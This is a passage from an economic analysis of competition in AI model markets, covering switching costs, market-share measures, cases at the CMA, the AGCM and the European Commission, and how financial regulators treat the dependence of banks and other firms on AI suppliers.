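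Usage records are consistent with the surveys, which count how many models a firm uses and not how much it uses each one. Most Azure customers that used several models sent nearly all their tokens to one of them. Such a firm would truthfully report using several models, but it would lose nearly all its AI work if the main one disappeared.

### Two investors, two market leaders

Surveys also disagree about which AI developer receives the most spending from companies. In January 2026, Wang and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, published in November, put Anthropic's share of enterprise API spending at 55% and OpenAI's at 31%. Each estimate came from an investor in the developer it ranked first, which for Menlo Ventures was Anthropic.

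The ten months between the two reports explain only a little of the difference in their results, because Menlo had already put Anthropic ahead in 2025, by 40% to 27%. The difference in samples explains more, because Wang and colleagues surveyed only very large companies and left out coding start-ups, which are among Anthropic's heaviest customers. An analyst who computes concentration from either survey must first decide which of these buyers belong in the market.

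In Menlo's figures, open-weight models had 19% of enterprise usage in 2026 but 4% of spending, which implies that they cost about 18% as much as closed models for the same usage. That is close to the 16% in Nagle and Yue's OpenRouter data. But open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter is more than three times their share among Menlo's enterprises, so OpenRouter is a poor guide to how far large firms have adopted them.

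### What firms say about moving

The results of surveys about switching itself seem to contradict one another. The table includes four of these surveys, among them Menlo Ventures (2025), a mid-year report on the model market, and Flanigan (2026), *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations*.

| Survey | Who answered | Sponsor | What they said |
|---|---|---|---|
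| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | 150 technical decision-makers at firms building AI applications | Investor in Anthropic and OpenRouter | 66% had upgraded with the same provider in the past year, 23% had not changed model and 11% had switched vendor |
| Flanigan, early 2026 | 542 US executives at organisations that pay for AI | Zapier, which sells software that connects apps and AI models | 89% thought they could switch vendor within four weeks |
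| IBM, early 2026 | 1,000 senior executives in 16 countries | IBM, which sells AI and cloud services | 71% said switching their main vendor or model would be difficult |
| Marshall, October 2026 | People who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees | VentureBeat, a news site | 47% had replaced a model in a working system in the past year |

IBM's 71% and Zapier's 89% can both be right, since a move can be difficult and still take less than a month. But Zapier's respondents were probably too optimistic. Two thirds of them had already tried to move between AI platforms, and 58% of those, or 38% of the whole sample, said the attempt had failed or taken much more effort than expected. Only 11% of the sample doubted that they could switch within four weeks, so at least 27% had struggled or failed and still thought they could.

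Among Marshall's respondents whose companies had already replaced a model, 36% said it took more than a month of engineering beyond the change of model itself, and 13% said it took almost no effort. For 45%, the new model did worse, and the company had to rework the application or return to the old model. These are probably the best survey figures on how hard it is to change models, but the question also covers upgrades to a newer model from the same developer, which tend to be easier. It also leaves out companies that considered a change and decided it would cost too much.

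Developers' shares can change quickly with little switching, which could reconcile Menlo's 11% with its estimate that OpenAI's share of enterprise usage fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025. Firms can give new work to a different developer, which is also how most rivals gained share on OpenRouter. Firms that already used both developers could also move work between them without thinking of it as switching.

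*How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of respondents' practical reasons for staying, and found that agents had made switching harder. A year earlier, most firms had designed their applications so that they could replace the model easily. One executive now said the company had tuned all its prompts for OpenAI and that its instructions for agents ran to many pages. Changing one step of an agent's work can also disrupt every later step, and quality is hard to check.

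The same survey found firms moving away from fine-tuning, partly because prompts are easier to carry to a new model. This reason applies more to simple applications than to agents. PayPal also moved away from fine-tuning after fine-tuning a model for its shopping agent, because it would have had to repeat the work for every new model.

Ben Kus, chief technology officer of Box, which sells online file storage to businesses, told VentureBeat that the choice of harness affects results more than the choice among leading models. Some harness tests support this and others don't, but it would explain why a firm with a well-tuned harness hesitates to change it. Other firms have no strong reason to switch models. Many of OpenAI's customers still use older models because they adopted them early and the models work well enough.

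In IBM's survey, 72% of respondents said they would accept a 20% increase in costs if it improved their strategic flexibility. They didn't have to pay it, so this is weak evidence of what firms would spend on a tested second model.

### When access ends

When users suddenly lose access to a model, researchers can observe what they do rather than rely on their predictions. This shows how replaceable the model is in the short run and under pressure, including how long switching takes and which users cannot switch. Like other second-choice evidence, it reveals little about how users would respond to a 5% price rise, because losing access forces loyal customers to leave too.

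In June 2025, Windsurf, a coding tool that offered models from several developers, lost nearly all of its direct supply of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models with less than a week's notice. OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy Windsurf. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and also cited limited computing capacity, according to The Decoder (2025).

Windsurf first looked to other hosts of the same models, which had some capacity but not enough. According to Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), it then stopped offering these models directly to free users, who could still use them with their own access key. It also cut the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter and recommended it as a strong alternative. Paying users had direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, by 16 July, about six weeks after the cut in access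 and after OpenAI's planned takeover of Windsurf had fallen through.

Windsurf already supported Gemini, so software was not the obstacle. The company ran short of capacity for a model its users wanted, and it evidently doubted that they would accept Gemini at the normal price. Even a full count of users who moved to Gemini would not give a reliable diversion ratio, because some would have switched because of the discount.

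OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o and its other older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users objected so strongly to losing GPT-4o that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the next day to bring it back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August, all paying users could choose it again (Willison, 2025). Firms using the API did not have to switch, because OpenAI kept the old models available there.

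GPT-5 was newer and came from the same developer, so switching required many users to learn or transfer almost nothing. They mainly missed GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth, a clear case of horizontal differentiation. However, VentureBeat also reported technical faults in GPT-5's first week, which would have made any old model look better.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement in 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That may understate users' attachment to it. If the figure covers all users, and only one in twenty paid and could choose GPT-4o, then 2% of those with a choice still used it each day. The outcry over the retirement shows that some users cared a lot, but not how many did. Fortune (2026) reported that some tried to rebuild GPT-4o through the API, which suggests that no other chatbot was a substitute for them.

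In 2026, the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out.

In August a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

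The government set the six-month deadline in advance, so it is at most a rough guide to how long replacement takes. It is far longer than the month most of Zapier's executives expected a switch to take, and military systems presumably need more approvals than a company's customer service does. The dispute also gave users a reason to delay, since a court might have made the move unnecessary. A price rise would have produced none of this, because the government objected to the supplier and not to the model's cost or quality.

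Short outages are the most common way to lose access. Executives surveyed by IBM reported an average of six AI-related disruptions in two years, mostly caused by vendors' services, and 81% said a seven-day outage would be severe or critical. In Zapier's survey, only 6% of respondents said they could lose their main AI vendor without interruption.

An outage has a clear start and end and usually has nothing to do with prices or new releases, so it could give a good estimate of where users go. Suppose a model that normally handles 1,000 requests an hour fails for four hours, and a rival's traffic rises from 500 requests an hour to 800. The rival has gained 1,200 of the 4,000 missing requests, or 30%. But some users wait for the first model to return. If it then handles 800 more requests than usual, only 3,200 requests were lost, and the rival's share of them is 37.5%.

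That figure would still describe the users who had a second model ready, such as OpenRouter customers who had named a fallback. The retailer needs ten weeks to change models, so it would move no traffic to the rival during an outage of four hours or a week. The amount of traffic that moves also depends on whether the rival has spare capacity and whether both models run on the same cloud. An analyst could compare outages of different lengths to measure how the share that moves grows with time, which can't be measured from a four-hour failure or a yearly retention rate alone.

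## What the measures mean for judging market concentration

Competition authorities have already defined several AI markets, mostly by asking what each product is for and who buys it. The published elasticities offer another way to define them, but each lacks a number required for the hypothetical monopolist test.

### How authorities have drawn the markets

In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi, and paid to license its technology. The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated the deal as a merger. In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA separated consumer chatbots from foundation models, the general-purpose models that chatbots run on. Consumers can't use a foundation model instead of a chatbot, because someone first has to fine-tune it and add safeguards. The CMA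 also distinguished chatbots built for one company's needs from free ones that people happen to use at work.

The CMA's evidence was mostly descriptive. It included Microsoft's internal documents, which placed models and chatbots at different layers of the supply chain, and questionnaire responses from rivals and potential customers. The CMA did not run a price-rise test. It left the exact market boundaries open because it found no competition concern under any plausible definition.

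It then estimated shares from web visits to 14 chatbots. It counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's because it considered that Microsoft's 2019 investment gave Microsoft material influence over OpenAI's policy. Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection together had 60 to 70% of UK visits in February 2024. Inflection's Pi had between 0 and 5% and ranked tenth.

Whether OpenAI's share is counted with Microsoft's matters more to the HHI than where the market's boundary is drawn. If Pi had 1% of visits, and Microsoft and OpenAI together had 62%, the deal raised the index by 124, enough for US agencies to presume harm. If OpenAI is not counted, Microsoft's Copilot had at most 5%, and the increase could not exceed 50.

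The CMA cleared the deal even with OpenAI included. Microsoft's documents rarely mentioned Inflection, and visits to Pi hardly grew while visits to many rivals increased. Pi's selling point was emotional intelligence, but the CMA thought rivals could easily copy it if consumers came to value it. In effect, the CMA judged, without using a diversion ratio, that few ChatGPT or Copilot users saw Pi as their next choice.

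Italy's competition authority, the AGCM (2025), opened a case against Meta for building its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp. Neither product charges consumers, so there was no price to raise to test whether users would switch. The AGCM defined one market for consumer messaging apps and another for AI services that answer general questions, because the two meet different needs and use different technology. Those criteria easily separate a messaging app from a chatbot, but they are less useful in closer cases, such as whether a search engine that writes answers competes with ChatGPT.

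In October 2025, Meta barred rival general-purpose assistants from the interface that businesses use to reach WhatsApp users. The European Commission took up the case for the European Economic Area except Italy, which it left to the AGCM, the Italian competition authority. Meta readmitted rivals in March 2026 for a fee, which the Commission considered effectively a ban. In June, the Commission ordered Meta to give rivals free access while it investigates. According to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta appeared to be dominant in messaging apps, and its ban threatened competition in the growing market for general-purpose AI assistants.

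Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The Commission, which published the full decision in October, rejected Meta's argument that rivals did not need WhatsApp (MLex, *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

The dispute is therefore about whether one route to users can replace another, and only indirectly about whether one assistant can replace another. In its commentary *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, the law firm Steptoe expects the main case to depend on whether access is indispensable to rivals or just attractive. Some facts favour Meta. The Spanish assistant Luzia started on WhatsApp in April 2023 but had its own app by January 2024, and Poke, a Californian assistant, also works through iMessage and text messages. A rival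 can evidently exist outside WhatsApp, but these examples don't show how many of its users would follow it there.

The ban may have produced the data to answer this. Assistants already on WhatsApp lost access on 15 January 2026, and Meta readmitted them for a fee on 4 March. By then the AGCM had imposed interim measures in Italy. If rivals stayed available to Italian users during those seven weeks, comparing Italy with Spain would show how many people moved to the rival's own app, how many moved to Meta AI and how many stopped using an assistant.

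In France, the Autorité de la concurrence's advisory *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. Its summary does not give the unit. Whatever the unit, three firms with a combined 84% give an HHI of at least 2,352, the value if their shares are equal. That is well above the US threshold of 1,800, so if a firm with 28% bought one with 2%, the HHI would rise by 112, enough for a presumption of harm.

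### What one seller's elasticity can settle

Egan and colleagues used card payments to estimate an elasticity of about −4.6 for one provider's subscriptions, and the test can use this figure directly. Suppose a provider has 1,000 subscribers who each pay $20 a month and cost $15.65 to serve, the cost implied by that elasticity. If the provider raises its price 5%, to $21, it loses about 230 subscribers. Its profit falls from $4,350 a month to about $4,120, so the provider is not a market by itself.

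The conclusion depends on the margin. If each subscriber cost $18 to serve, the same price rise would lift profit from $2,000 to $2,310, because the provider would lose only $2 of profit on each departing subscriber. The rise would be profitable only at margins below about 17%. The test would therefore treat a provider selling close to cost to win users as a market of its own, more because its price is low than because it lacks rivals.

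The −4.6 is not enough to determine whether all paid chatbots together form a market, because that also depends on how many of the 230 lost subscribers would pay a rival instead. With a margin of about 22%, paid chatbots form a market if more than about 19% of those subscribers, or 43 of the 230, would pay a rival. If 60 did, a single owner of all the paid chatbots could raise every price by 5% and each provider's profit would grow to about $4,440. If only 20 did, profit would fall to about $4,230, and the analyst would have to widen the market, perhaps to include free chatbots or office software with AI built in.

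The ratio could be above or below 19%, depending on which model is applied to the same consumers. A plain logit would put it below 1%, while Egan and colleagues' demand model, which allows for a shared taste for AI, points to a much larger one. Their model covers all four providers, so it could produce the ratio directly.

Even if paid chatbots are a market, the same diversion would create less upward pricing pressure in a merger of two chatbots than in a merger of two API developers. If 26% of lost subscribers went to the other merging chatbot, the gross upward pricing pressure index would be about 6% at a 22% margin. With the same diversion between API models, it would be almost 20% at the 75% margin that Anthropic reportedly described to a partner.

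### Putting the developer estimates through the test

The estimates for API buyers are much lower. The last column of the table shows how high a single seller's margin would have to be for a 5% price rise to lose money.

| Estimate | Seller that raises its price | Elasticity | Sales lost after a 5% rise | Margin above which the rise loses money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and colleagues | One chatbot provider | −4.6 | 23% | 17% |
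| OpenRouter, GPT-5.6 Terra | One closed model | −1.8 | 9% | 51% |
| OpenRouter, GPT-5.6 Luna | One closed model | −1.1 | 5.5% | 86% |
| Demirer and colleagues | One host of an open-weight model | −1.11 | 5.6% | 85% |
| Lisk | One developer's models in one tier | −0.78 | 3.9% | None below 100% |

Taken literally, the fourth row implies that every company hosting an open-weight model is a monopolist, even where ten others sell the same model. That estimate comes from daily price changes and a router's automatic choice of host, which do not show what customers would do over the year or so that a market definition normally covers. An authority should not use the last three rows to define a market. Terra's figure is more usable, and at a 75% margin it implies that Terra alone is not a market.

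The next candidate market is all closed models together. In Lisk's model, 84% of the sales that a closed product loses go to other closed products and only 3% go to open-weight ones. With Terra's elasticity and a 75% margin, closed models are a market if they recapture more than 31% of one another's lost sales. Lisk's 84% is well above that threshold, but it depends heavily on the groups Lisk chose in advance and the assumed size of the wider market.

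Usage during the GPT-5.6 discounts suggests that recapture could be below 31%. Total traffic on OpenRouter grew during the discounts, and if much of what Terra gained was new work, a price rise would mostly end that work instead of moving it to a rival. An authority needs to know how the lost sales divide between closed models, open-weight models and no model at all. Lisk's data also stop in February 2026, when open-weight models had about a fifth of the tokens studied. Open-weight models have since passed two thirds of OpenRouter's tokens.

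An authority that defines a market of closed models could also define a wider one that includes open-weight models. The narrow market is probably the better starting point for assessing a merger between two developers of closed models, but it would be useless for a merger between two hosts.

### Can open-weight models cap prices without winning share?

Some economists and developers argue that market shares understate the effect of open-weight models, because a closed developer has to keep its price low enough that customers don't switch. The furniture retailer is one example of how this could work. Its closed model costs 3.3 cents a conversation, and an open-weight one would cost about 0.4 cents. But if the open-weight model resolved one percentage point fewer queries, the retailer would spend another 4 cents a conversation on human staff, which is more than it would save by switching, so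 it would keep the closed model.

Before switching costs, the closed developer could raise its price to about 4.4 cents per conversation before the retailer gained by moving. Spreading the $96,000 cost of leaving over a year's 12 million conversations adds 0.8 cents, so the ceiling is about 5.2 cents, 58% above today's price. The open-weight model therefore limits what the retailer pays even though the retailer doesn't use it. If the quality gap were five points, however, the ceiling would be about 21 cents, too high to limit the price in practice.

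Recent prices fit this pattern. In July 2026, OpenAI steeply cut the price of its cheap Luna model, while Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at twice the price of Opus 5. Open-weight models probably cap prices for routine work, where they are nearly as good as closed models, but do little to hold down prices at the frontier.

The elasticities also suggest that most API buyers pay some way below their ceiling. A buyer paying close to the ceiling would leave after a small price rise, so a developer with many such customers would face an elasticity far larger than 1. If developers raised prices to the ceiling, the measured elasticity would be high and open-weight models would look like close substitutes, as other wrapping materials did in the cellophane case.

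### Shares depend on what the analyst counts

Market shares can mislead because they don't reflect the influence of a seller that holds prices down without making sales. There is also no agreed unit for measuring them. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examines turnover, tokens, downloads and web traffic, and finds it hard to get comparable data that cover the whole market.

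Microsoft made a similar objection to the CMA's use of web visits, which leave out mobile apps and assistants built into other software, such as the Copilot in Microsoft's office programs. Downloads exist only for open-weight models, and one download may serve a single hobbyist or a host with thousands of customers. Revenue leaves out free use and, for open-weight developers, use of their models when other companies host them.

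The leader changes with the unit and with the group of buyers:

| What is counted | Buyers and date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits | UK visitors to 14 chatbots, April 2024 | 50–60% | 5–10% |
| Paying customers | US card users who pay for a chatbot, April 2026 | About 83% | About 17% |
| Subscription spending billed directly | UK consumers, July 2026 | 53% | 29% |
| API spending | Enterprises surveyed by Menlo Ventures, 2026 | 31% | 55% |

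The last two rows each have an HHI of roughly 4,000, so an authority that looked only at the index would find the two markets equally concentrated. But a case about a dominant firm would be against OpenAI in one market and Anthropic in the other.

In other cases, the unit of measurement changes the HHI itself. Open-weight models have about 69% of the tokens on OpenRouter but perhaps 26% of the spending. If two closed developers split the closed share 60 to 40 and six open-weight developers split the rest equally, the HHI would be 1,293 measured in tokens and 2,960 measured in spending.

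Suppose the two closed developers merge. Measured by tokens, the index rises to 1,754, still under the US threshold of 1,800. The merger would be presumed harmful only because the combined share of 31% exceeds the separate 30% limit. Measured by spending, the merged firm would have 74% of the market.

Spending is usually the better unit for questions about price, because the hypothetical monopolist test weights lost sales by the profit on them. The number of regular users is more informative about which assistant people will come to use by default, since most regular users pay nothing.

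Thomas draws the more radical conclusion that where nobody can measure shares across the whole market, defining the market, measuring shares and assessing market power merge into a single analysis of competition and its effects. The CMA came close to this approach in its treatment of Pi. But an authority without reliable shares can't use any presumption that depends on them, such as the one in the US guidelines, and has to prove the harm from the start.

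### Concentration by task

Demirer and colleagues calculated the HHI for each kind of work that OpenRouter classifies. Over 2025 it was between 3,000 and 5,000 for many of them, including programming, health and marketing, which is about the HHI of a market split equally among two or three developers. In translation it approached 8,000, about what it would be if one developer had 89% of the tokens and another had the remaining 11%.

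The index for all tasks combined was much lower, because different developers lead in different tasks. Suppose developer A has 80% of translation and 20% of programming, developer B has the reverse, and the two tasks are the same size. Each task has an HHI of 6,800, but the two combined have an HHI of 5,000.

Which of these numbers matters depends on whether a developer can charge different prices for different tasks. Demirer and colleagues warn that their categories are not antitrust markets. A developer with a monopoly on models for translation could exploit translators only by charging them more than programmers for the same tokens, which is difficult when both groups buy through one API at one list price. Competition for programmers then protects translators too. But the maker of an app sold only for translation could set a separate price.

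Translation also shows that concentration may reveal little about prices. Its users paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, among the lowest prices of any task, against $1.40 for search engine optimisation. They mostly chose models with modest benchmark scores, and any general-purpose model can translate, so a rival with no translation customers today could start serving them immediately. Translation is also a small category on OpenRouter, so one large application that sends all its text to one model could account for much of the 8,000.

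The index is about the same for models as for developers, which suggests that each leading developer has one main model for each task. Demirer and colleagues instead take it as a sign that the several models people use for a task often come from one developer. That seems mistaken, because the index would then be higher for developers than for models. For example, two models from one developer with 30% each add 1,800 to the model index and 3,600 to the developer index.

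### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve it more cheaply than two or more. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in 2023 that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, because training a model is very expensive and serving another customer costs little. They expected intense competition behind the frontier. At the frontier, they wanted authorities to keep the market open to challengers and stop any monopoly from spreading into products built on the models.

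The size of the effect depends on how much of a developer's cost is training. Suppose training a frontier model costs $3 billion and serving all customers costs $1 billion. One developer would spend $4 billion. Two developers with half the customers each would together spend $7 billion, or 75% more. If serving all customers costs $9 billion instead, one developer would spend $12 billion and two would spend $15 billion, or 25% more.

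The second example is probably closer to the present. *AI agents*, the Autorité de la concurrence's press release for the French opinion, says that running models costs much more than training them and that the running cost grows with use. This weakens the argument for natural monopoly but doesn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier version typically loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period. Developers therefore have to train replacements often. Training twice a year in the second example would bring the totals to $15 billion and $21 billion, and the extra cost of a second developer back up to 40%.

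Buyers also benefit from having several developers. If six models each do best at something, as in Artificial Analysis' index, a single supplier would have to match all of them or leave some customers worse off. Buyers could therefore lose from a monopoly even if one company could serve the whole market at a lower cost than several could.

In 2025, no company had a monopoly on OpenRouter and the lead changed hands often, but few new companies started selling closed models. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in the year, and none of the ten most used models in December had existed in February. The number of companies selling closed models stayed at ten from April onwards, while the number of open-weight developers reached 75. Demirer and colleagues suggest that new closed developers face diminishing returns.

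Egan and colleagues forecast that competition will limit providers' pricing power, which gives less reason to worry about concentration, at least for consumers. Their elasticity estimate supports this forecast as long as the providers stay separate. It doesn't show what would happen if two of them merged or all of them raised prices together, because that depends on the diversion between them. The estimate is also for subscribers, who can leave more easily than firms that have built a model into their software.

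### Acting early, and the worry about bundling

The International Center for Law & Economics has argued against early intervention in AI markets. Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, made a similar case in 2024. On this view, new developers keep entering, partnerships with large technology companies pay for much of that entry, and an authority that acts before it understands the market may block the arrangements that keep the market competitive.

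Changes in market share give this argument some support. A regulator that had picked a dominant firm from Menlo Ventures' 2023 figures for enterprise usage would have chosen OpenAI, whose share soon fell by half. Early orders can also fail in court. Steptoe notes that the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health in 2001, but the court suspended them within months and the Commission later withdrew them.

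Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, made the opposite argument when she announced the Meta order, saying that "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted". *Reaching tipping point*, a commentary by the law firm Hausfeld, links this to her view that authorities acted too slowly in earlier waves of technology. Interim measures are still rare, and the Meta order was only the second under the Commission's current powers.

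Authorities worry more about a company placing an average model where everyone will see it than about one model being better than the rest. About 90% of Italians use WhatsApp each month, and Meta AI is in its search bar. The French authority observes that models perform increasingly alike. If that is right, people gain little by looking beyond the assistant in front of them, and placement decides which one they use. Close functional substitutability then makes bundling more effective, so evidence that models are alike can't rule out the bundling concern.

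The evidence that users would stay put is mixed. AGCM warned that people could become "locked in" to Meta AI because its answers improve as it learns about them, and it also cited consumers' reluctance to change their habits, according to National Technology News' *Italy expands antitrust action against Meta over WhatsApp AI tools*. The French authority also considers stored histories a barrier to switching between agents, and wants users to be able to take their data with them. Card records seem to contradict this, since more than half of subscribers stop paying within a year, but those people had chosen a chatbot and paid for it. WhatsApp users received one without asking, and the subscription study based on replaced cards suggests that people in that position often do nothing.

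The Commission can act without defining a market by using the Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on large platforms that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. In July 2026 it ordered Google to give rival assistants equal access to features of its Android phone software, with most of the changes due by 1 August 2027. The Commission based the order on a forecast that Gemini is uniquely placed to become the leading assistant on mobile devices. In the card data up to April 2026, Google kept fewer of its paying subscribers than any of the other three providers, though people who pay for Gemini may behave differently from people who find it on their phone.

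### Data an authority could demand

Researchers work with the data that firms publish or license to them. A competition authority can compel firms to produce the rest, most of which is in records they already keep.

| Number the tests need | Records that contain it | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion between paid chatbots | Cancellations after a price change, matched to later payments | Providers, card processors, app stores |
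| Diversion between API models | Each customer's monthly spending by developer | Large clouds, routers |
| Margin | Computing costs that fall when sales fall | Developers, clouds |
| Split between closed and open-weight models | Tokens served for each model | Hosts, and surveys of firms that run their own |
| Response to negotiated prices | Dates when discounts ended, with usage before and after | Developers |

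Cloud providers' billing records are probably the most useful source. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each sell several developers' models to the same firms, so their records show whether a customer that cut its spending on one model raised it on another in the same month. A customer might also have moved to a developer's own API, so the authority would have to match the cloud providers' records with the developers'.

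Price changes unrelated to demand would help most. Companies commonly test different prices on random groups of customers, and an authority could ask for the results of any such tests on subscriptions. Google's June 2026 price cut on its entry-level plan is weaker evidence, but the company's records would show how many new subscribers had been paying a rival the month before.

A survey could quickly estimate the diversion ratio for consumers. To tell whether it is above or below 19%, with a margin of error of three points, an authority would need answers from about 660 people who had cancelled a subscription because of its price, and should check those answers against payment records. Thomas also recommends surveys, which are almost the only way to count firms that download a model and run it on their own computers.

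The authority has to ask every large rival for data, including those outside the case. The CMA collected monthly user numbers from Microsoft, Inflection and several other companies, but some key figures were missing, so it could not calculate shares. It also lost about five weeks in the spring of 2024 because Microsoft and Inflection had not fully answered its formal requests for information. A new frontier model can take a large share of OpenRouter's traffic in five weeks, so an authority that starts collecting data only when a merger arises may be measuring a market that has already changed.

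## What the measures mean for judging systemic risk

A competition authority wants to know whether buyers would leave a supplier that raised its price, while a financial supervisor wants to know whether, and how quickly, banks could replace a supplier that stopped working. If many banks depend on one supplier and none can replace it quickly, its failure can disrupt all of them at once. Supervisors call this systemic risk. The EU's AI Act uses the same term for a different danger, the large-scale harm that a very capable model could do.

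### Two meanings of systemic risk

The size of the disruption from a model failure depends directly on operational substitutability. Suppose thirty banks screen card payments with the same model, and it fails. Banks that can switch to another model within an hour will delay some payments. Banks that need ten weeks have to approve payments unscreened or hold them, which also harms shops and customers who never dealt with the AI supplier.

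Under the AI Act, systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, such as the ability to help someone carry out a major cyberattack. *Article 51* classifies a model as having systemic risk if technical evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

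In such a decision, the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists them as the model's number of parameters, training data, training computation, types of input and output, capabilities (including its autonomy and the tools it can use), number of registered end users, and reach among businesses. The Act presumes that this reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

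The criteria do not include substitutability. A model used by 10,000 firms has the same reach whether they could replace it in an afternoon or would need more than a year. An older, smaller model might fall outside the class even if most of a country's hospitals depended on it.

Close substitutes can make the second kind of risk harder to control. If a regulator restricts one model because it helps attackers break into computers, the attackers may switch to another that works as well, so the restriction has to cover both.

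### How regulators score substitutability

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, scores the largest banks in five equally weighted categories, including substitutability. For substitutability, it measures each bank's share of large banks' payments, underwriting and trading, and of the assets they hold in custody for clients. Custody and payments each count for a third of the category score. A bank with 24% of custody, 6% of payments and none of the rest would score 1,000, while a bank that did everything would score 10,000.

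The Basel Committee caps the substitutability category at 500, because without the cap it raised the scores of banks that dominate custody and payments more than intended. At the cap, the category adds 100 points to a bank's overall score. A total of 130 puts the bank on the list of systemically important banks, which must hold extra capital.

This method uses market share as a stand-in for how hard a provider is to replace. Applied to AI, it would give the same score to a closed developer and a host of open-weight models if each had 40% of banks' token use, even though the host's customers could get the same model from another host.

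The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is closer to what a supervisor of AI needs. It sets four criteria for deciding which technology suppliers are critical to finance. The first three are the effect of a failure, the importance of the financial firms that rely on the supplier, and how much those firms rely on it for critical functions. The fourth is substitutability, which covers the lack of real alternatives and the cost, time and risk of moving data and work elsewhere.

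Much of the evidence comes from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. For services that support critical functions, the firms rate each supplier on a four-step scale from easily substitutable to not substitutable. These ratings are forecasts, and the firms may be as optimistic about switching as the executives in Zapier's survey.

In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. By law, the Treasury must consider how important the supplier's services are and how many firms use them. The law doesn't list substitutability separately, but the regulators who advise the Treasury have treated a lack of substitutes as among the factors that can make a failure worse.

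### Whether the regimes cover AI developers

The EU's supervisors published their first DORA list on 18 November 2025, naming 19 companies, which Vixio's *ESAs’ List Of Critical ICT Providers Marks A Key Milestone* describes as systemically important and difficult to substitute. The UK's first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered companies from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

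Neither initial list included OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company whose main business is developing models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, are on both lists as suppliers of cloud and other technology services to finance. The UK government expects to add more suppliers over time, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026).

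If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, part of its supply chain is therefore under direct oversight. That oversight concerns the resilience of Amazon's services. It would presumably not stop Anthropic from withdrawing the model, so the bank needs its own plan for a withdrawal.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has gone furthest in asking for data on AI suppliers. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) suggests that authorities track the relative cost and performance of AI services, the cost and time of switching, the number of competing suppliers, and the number of firms that use vertically integrated systems, where one company supplies several layers. The FSB found little evidence that authorities were assessing substitutability in depth. Fewer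 than half of the authorities that answered its survey collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often.

The FSB suggests using public leaderboards to compare cost and performance. Leaderboards are easy to consult, but they cover only functional substitutability and don't show whether a bank has tested the second-ranked model on its own work.

Dependence on AI in finance was growing but still limited when the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed UK firms in 2024. The three most-named model suppliers received 44% of mentions, up from 18% in 2022. Firms rated only about 16% of the AI uses built by third parties as highly material. These figures are now two years old, and they count uses, so a model that screens every payment counts the same as one that summarises meetings.

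In August 2026, FSB chair Andrew Bailey warned that finance's dependence on a handful of technology suppliers could undermine confidence across the system, Seers reported for Reuters. He considered AI's effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern. In October, the FSB gave the G20 its final guidance on adopting AI, according to Basar (2026) in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*. The June draft asked financial firms to manage concentration and continuity risks from AI suppliers, but the law firm Orrick (2026) noted that the FSB had not designed it for the risks of frontier models.

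The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body, told the FSB that good practice at each firm may not be enough when the risk comes from many firms using AI in the same way. Calculations of spare capacity support this view.

### Rivals without room for more customers

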